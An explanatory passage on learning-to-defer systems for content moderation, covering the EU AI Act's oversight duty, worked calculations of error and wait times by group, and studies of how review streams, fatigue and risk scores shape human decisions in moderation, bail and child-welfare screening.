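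The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not ordinary content moderation. An amendment postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act doesn't require people to review every decision, or the same share of each group's cases. Lenders (2024) noted in a workshop paper that oversight rules give no practical guidance for systems that make thousands of decisions, too many for anyone to check by hand.

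### A check by group

The platform can check its deferrals with a few figures for each group. Suppose group B's posts wait longer because few moderators read its dialect, and the classifier would get 30% of group A's deferred posts wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 10% | 25% |
| Average wait for a deferred post | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Average wait over all posts | 0.4 hours | 2.25 hours |
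| Moderators' error on deferred posts | 14% | 24% |
| Classifier's error on the same posts | 30% | 40% |

Review prevents 16 mistakes per hundred deferred posts in each group, so the higher deferral rate in group B looks justified. Group B's longer wait is harder to justify, because averaged over all posts it is more than five times as long, although the deferral rate is only two and a half times as high. Hiring moderators who read the dialect would help more than deferring fewer posts. If the classifier's error on group B's deferred posts were 25% instead of 40%, review would prevent only one mistake per hundred, and the platform should defer fewer of them. The platform should also check posts just inside the deferral threshold separately, because reviewing them may prevent no mistakes even when the average across all deferred posts is good.

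In Tasar's simulations, when reviewers were right 85% of the time about one group and 95% about the other, sending more of the first group to review made the accuracy gap up to 2.2 times as large. When reviewers could handle only 10% of cases and the system refused everyone they couldn't review, the gap grew by about 40%.

The platform should also calculate the deferral rate and the wait for harmless posts alone. More of group B's posts are violations, which may explain part of the difference in deferral rates, but people whose harmless posts are deferred have to wait even though they broke no rule.

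## When people's decisions change with the system

The methods for training and adjusting a deferral rule assume that a moderator's chance of misjudging a post depends only on the moderator and the post, not on which other posts arrive that day or what the classifier predicts. If this holds, a designer can use old decisions about a set of posts to predict h, the human error on deferred cases, under any new rule.

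Suppose the platform measured the moderators' 24% error on group B's deferred posts before it introduced the rule, when moderators still reviewed every post. If their error on the deferred posts rises to 30% once they review only those posts, group B's overall error is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 30% = 16.5% instead of 15%. The same rise in group A would add only 0.6 points to its overall error, because the platform defers a tenth of that group's posts. A general decline in moderators' accuracy therefore raises overall error most in the group with the highest share of its posts deferred, and a rule that met a 15% error bound in testing could exceed it in use.

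### Lopsided streams

Deferral changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, including the joint method of Mozannar and colleagues. In the training data, 3.2% of scans showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the scans with a collapsed lung.

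If collapsed lungs are equally rare among new patients, they still make up only 12% to 16% of the deferred scans, though this is a more even mix than in the hospital's scans as a whole. The mix can shift much more when a class is rare in the training data but common in use. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class rare in the training data for tweets and for photographs of galaxies, its share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% in five of six tests.

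They then studied how such a stream affects people. 226 participants each classified 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth, which gave 33,900 decisions. Smooth galaxies made up 90%, 50% or 10% of the images each participant saw. The images came from the same two pools in every condition, and nobody received feedback.

Participants did worse on whichever class dominated their stream. They correctly classified 62% of the smooth images in the mostly smooth stream, 72% in the even stream and 79% in the mostly non-smooth stream, although the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Apart from this interaction with image class, the stream had no significant effect on accuracy. But most images in a lopsided stream belong to the class that people misjudge more often there, so average accuracy was 65% or 66% in the lopsided streams and 75% in the even one.

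This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets because of their rarity. Earlier researchers had found that effect among newly trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants behaved more like exam candidates who begin to doubt themselves after six "B" answers in a row. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since they imply that participants answered "smooth" about 57% of the time when 90% of the images were smooth and about 40% of the time when 10% were, as if they expected a fairly even mix.

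In the lopsided streams, participants who changed their answer after a long run of identical answers were wrong more often than those who changed after a short run. This second piece of evidence is weaker because the same pattern would appear even if expectations had no effect. For example, if a person is right about 80% of the images in each class and 90% of the images are smooth, a long run of identical answers is almost always a run of "smooth". The change is then to "not smooth", which is usually wrong. This person would be right in 80% of changes after a single answer, but in only 34% of changes after five identical answers. The study's statistical model adjusts for individual images, which may remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

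The experiment compared classes of image, not protected groups. A similar change could still affect groups unequally if their deferred posts contain different proportions of harmless posts and violations. Suppose most deferred posts are harmless and, as a result, the moderators' error rate rises by 10 percentage points on harmless posts and falls by 7 on violations. If 90% of group A's deferred posts are harmless and 60% of group B's are, the moderators' error rate rises by 8.3 points for group A and 3.2 for group B.

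Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the mix may be uneven, but have not tested this. The platform could also send people some posts that the classifier would otherwise have decided itself. Choosing these posts from the rarer class, as far as the classifier can identify it, would make the mix more even.

### Fatigue

Accuracy in the galaxy experiment didn't decline over the 150 images, but a moderator's shift is much longer. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day instead of the usual 50 or so. They point out that existing deferral methods would send the same case to an expert whether fresh or exhausted.

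Their own method decides whether to defer based on the case and how many cases the expert has already judged in the session. A hard case may go to the expert early on but stay with the classifier later. They trained the method on simulated experts whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. One such expert starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. On four image datasets, the method was more accurate than earlier ones that deferred equally often. All the experiments used simulated fatigue, and none measured error by group.

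Fatigue can create a gap between groups if their cases arrive at different times. Suppose the moderators get 20% of group B's deferred posts wrong in the first half of a shift and 28% in the second half. If the posts arrive evenly, the moderators' error on them is 24%. If most of group B lives in another time zone and all its deferred posts arrive in the second half, the moderators' error is 28% and the group's overall error is 16%. A fatigue-aware rule might leave more of these posts to the classifier, but the classifier gets 40% of them wrong, so staggering the moderators' shifts would be better.

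### Advice that hides the group

Seeing the classifier's predictions may also change moderators' decisions. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that when moderators are prejudiced, giving them predictions that ignore group membership can increase disparities between groups.

In their model, a person estimates a score for people from two groups who are otherwise alike. The person believes that the groups' average scores differ by δ, but the true difference is a smaller amount, Δ. The advice is either one average of past scores for both groups together or a separate average for each group. A joint average tells the person about the general level of the scores but nothing about the difference, so the gap in the person's estimates remains δ. With separate averages, the expected gap becomes

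**(1 − w) × δ + w × Δ**

where w is the weight that the person gives to the data. In the simplest case, w = nτ² / (nτ² + 2σ²), where n is the number of past scores, half from each group, τ² is the variance of the person's beliefs about each group's average, and σ² is the variance of individual scores. The weight is therefore higher when there are more data and when the person is less sure of the initial belief.

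If the person believes in a gap of 10 points, the true gap is 2 and w is 0.75, the expected gaps are:

| | Joint average | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | 0 points | 2 points |
| Person decides with the advice | 10 points | 4 points |

Hiding the group removes the gap when the software decides, but leaves all of a person's bias in place when that person decides. Someone who gets no advice also keeps the full 10-point gap, so ordinary deferral doesn't correct this kind of mistaken belief. The argument assumes the person is willing to learn, so it doesn't apply to people whose beliefs no evidence would change, or who dislike a group and don't care whether their estimates are right.

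Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 participants to predict how well other people had done on a mathematics test. The participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and an average score for similar people. Women had done slightly better than men. When the averages combined men and women, participants predicted on average that men had done better. When the averages were separate for men and women, the predicted gap was indistinguishable from zero.

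Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a second comparison complicates them. When the men and women had the same mix of ages and education, participants with gender-blind averages rated them about equally. Separate averages made the predictions more accurate but widened the gap, this time in women's favour. The participants had apparently misunderstood how education relates to scores among women rather than simply underrating women. Both comparisons measured gaps in predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how separate averages would affect the groups' error rates. Many employers and lenders would also face the legal objections to group-specific scores described earlier.

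### Following the same advice differently

People may also accept advice more readily about one group than about another. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people recruited online to estimate the chance that a defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. They made 13,850 predictions about 500 real defendants whose outcomes were known. About half of the participants saw a risk score from an algorithm and the others did not. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated

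**influence = (t − c) / (r − c)**

where t is the average prediction of participants who saw the score, c is the average of those who didn't, and r is the score itself. If participants without the score say 40%, the score is 50% and participants who see it say 46%, its influence is 0.6.

When the score was lower than participants' own estimates, its influence was nearly the same for black and white defendants, at 0.61 and 0.60. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones (p = 0.02). Participants went above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones, and below it for 29% of black defendants and 37% of white ones. Race did not predict these departures once Green and Chen accounted for defendants' other characteristics. Participants raised their predictions for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, which the score had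 already counted and which were more common among the black defendants.

More encouragingly, seeing the score reduced participants' false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, although the algorithm alone would have had a rate of 10.1%. Participants who saw the score had a false positive rate of 18.3% for black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants, a gap of 9.3 points. For both races, the score moved participants about 39% of the way from their unaided rate to the algorithm's. The gap with the score is therefore roughly a weighted average of the unaided participants' gap and the algorithm's gap, so the score narrowed the gap only if the algorithm's was smaller.

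A later experiment, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), reproduced the difference in influence in one of its conditions but did not reproduce the difference in departures. In this later experiment, the algorithm had the largest racial disparity in false positive and false negative rates, people without advice had one of the smallest, and people with informed advice fell in between. Advice from a more accurate model with a larger disparity can thus widen a gap in error rates. The participants in Green and Chen's experiment were members of the public, so the effects may differ in size or direction for judges.

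### A randomised trial with a judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested a risk score in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge received the score and a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of these cases, and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge didn't see it.

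The trial measured errors by group. Bail decisions have the same selective labels problem as loans, but random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in error anyway. A false negative here is a person whom the judge releases without bail and who then offends or misses court, and a false positive is a person who has to post bail but would have caused no trouble. The share of people who would cause trouble if released is the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. Every extra false negative therefore means one fewer correct bail decision, and if the number of bail decisions is unchanged, it also means one extra false positive. With all quantities as shares of all cases,

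**change in error = 2 × change in false negatives + change in cash bail decisions**

The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it, a rise of 0.4 points. If false negatives had fallen by one point, error would have fallen by 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points. The formula also works within each group, but it requires that the score affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

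Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in error overall or among white people, non-white people, men or women. The score had no detectable effect on disparities in error, but fewer than 900 of the cases involved non-white people, so a change of several points would have been easy to miss. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge made, especially for non-white people.

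In an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, Imai and Jiang (2020) looked at decisions instead. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports only suggestive evidence that the score widened the existing difference between decisions about men and women and had little effect on racial differences.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. In a Virginia sentencing study they describe, judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give black defendants longer sentences, and the influence of the advice declined over time. Green and Chen report the same decline for bail in Kentucky. After the state required judges to consider a risk score in 2011, releases without a financial condition rose slightly and then fell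 back towards their old level, with no effect on racial disparities in the decisions. A pilot lasting only a few months could have overestimated the long-term effect in both states.

### Child-welfare screening

Results from child-protection agencies have been more favourable. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, and reports with the highest scores are investigated by default unless a supervisor overrides this.

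Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, that the workers' screening decisions had a smaller racial disparity than the tool's would have had alone. According to GroupLens' 2022 article of the same name, a few workers deliberately tried to reduce the disparity, but most said the reduction was a side effect of looking at each family's whole situation. For example, one worker ignored a parent's prison sentence from ten years earlier. The comparison concerns decision rates, and it does not show that the tool reduced the workers' own disparity.

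Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used records from 2010 to 2020 to study how an algorithmic tool affected racial gaps in child protection decisions. Before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

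Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that false positive and false negative rates fell for both Black and white children. These error rates are less certain than the decision rates, because the study uses later removals to judge whether a screening decision was right. The agency also decides removals, and is less likely to remove a child whom nobody investigates, so some false negatives probably go uncounted. The study also compares the years before and after the tool's introduction instead of assigning the tool at random.

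Two randomised trials elsewhere avoid that last problem. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm's score for a random selection of cases. Access reduced child injuries by 29% and reduced the agency's contact with Black families, though only about 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. There was no evidence that racial disparities in decisions or outcomes had widened. Both trials measured decisions and harm to children, which arguably matter more than error rates, but neither result can give a value of h for each group.

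All these agencies use their algorithms for advice, not deferral. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how moderators would respond to a stream of posts chosen by a deferral rule, and the platform has to find that out itself.

### Re-estimating human error after launch

The platform can treat its first estimates of human error as provisional and update them in a cycle:

1. Pilot the new system with the moderators who will actually use it, while others continue with the old stream.
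2. Obtain reliable labels for a random sample of each group's deferred posts, and estimate human error for each group under the new stream.
3. Retrain the deferral rule, and the classifier if possible, with these estimates.
4. Pilot the retrained system, because it produces yet another stream.

To test a deferral rule, the platform should assign whole moderators or whole shifts at random, as Pesenti and colleagues assigned whole participants. Randomizing case by case, as the Dane County trial did to determine whether the judge saw a score, would not work because each moderator would receive a mixture of the old and new streams. To compare individual gaps, the platform should have each moderator make the same number of decisions in both arms, since unequal numbers can create a false improvement, as in the parole experiment. If moderators will see predictions or uncertainty warnings, the pilot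 should include them in their final form, because people may not use warnings well even if the law prefers them.

The platform needs about 860 of group B's deferred posts in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in human error from 24% to 30%. The queue in the example supplies only 500 in total, so the pilot would need about three and a half queues of that size. It would need more if moderators differed greatly, because many decisions by one person are less informative than the same number spread over several people.

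The human error rate can rise after launch because moderators have become less accurate, or because a better classifier keeps more of the easy posts and defers posts that are harder on average. To distinguish the two causes, the platform can add posts with known labels and a fixed level of difficulty to both streams. If the error rate on these posts rises too, people's behaviour has changed. With 200 such posts from a group, the estimated error rate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

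Retraining doesn't always settle on one rule. Suppose the moderators get 30% of group B's deferred posts wrong when they receive all 500 of them, but only 24% when they receive 400. The classifier would be wrong on 27% of the 100 borderline posts. After the first pilot, the platform sees a human error rate of 30%, so it returns those 100 posts to the classifier. The human error rate then falls to 24%, so the next round of retraining defers the posts again.

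| Group B | 500 posts deferred | 400 posts deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's mistakes | 180 | 207 |
| Moderators' mistakes | 150 | 96 |
| Group error | 16.5% | 15.2% |

The platform should stop retraining now and keep the rule that defers 400 posts. It can only tell this by comparing the two rules' final errors, each measured under that rule's own stream, because each estimate of human error, taken alone, favours switching to the other rule.

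New staff are a reason to repeat the cycle even if the software stays the same. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced child-welfare screeners followed the risk score more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. As those colleagues leave, an agency's decisions may follow the score more closely and reproduce more of any differences in its errors between groups. The moderation platform should remeasure human error after a large change in staff, a new classifier or a revision of its content rules, and check a smaller sample from each group at regular intervals in between.
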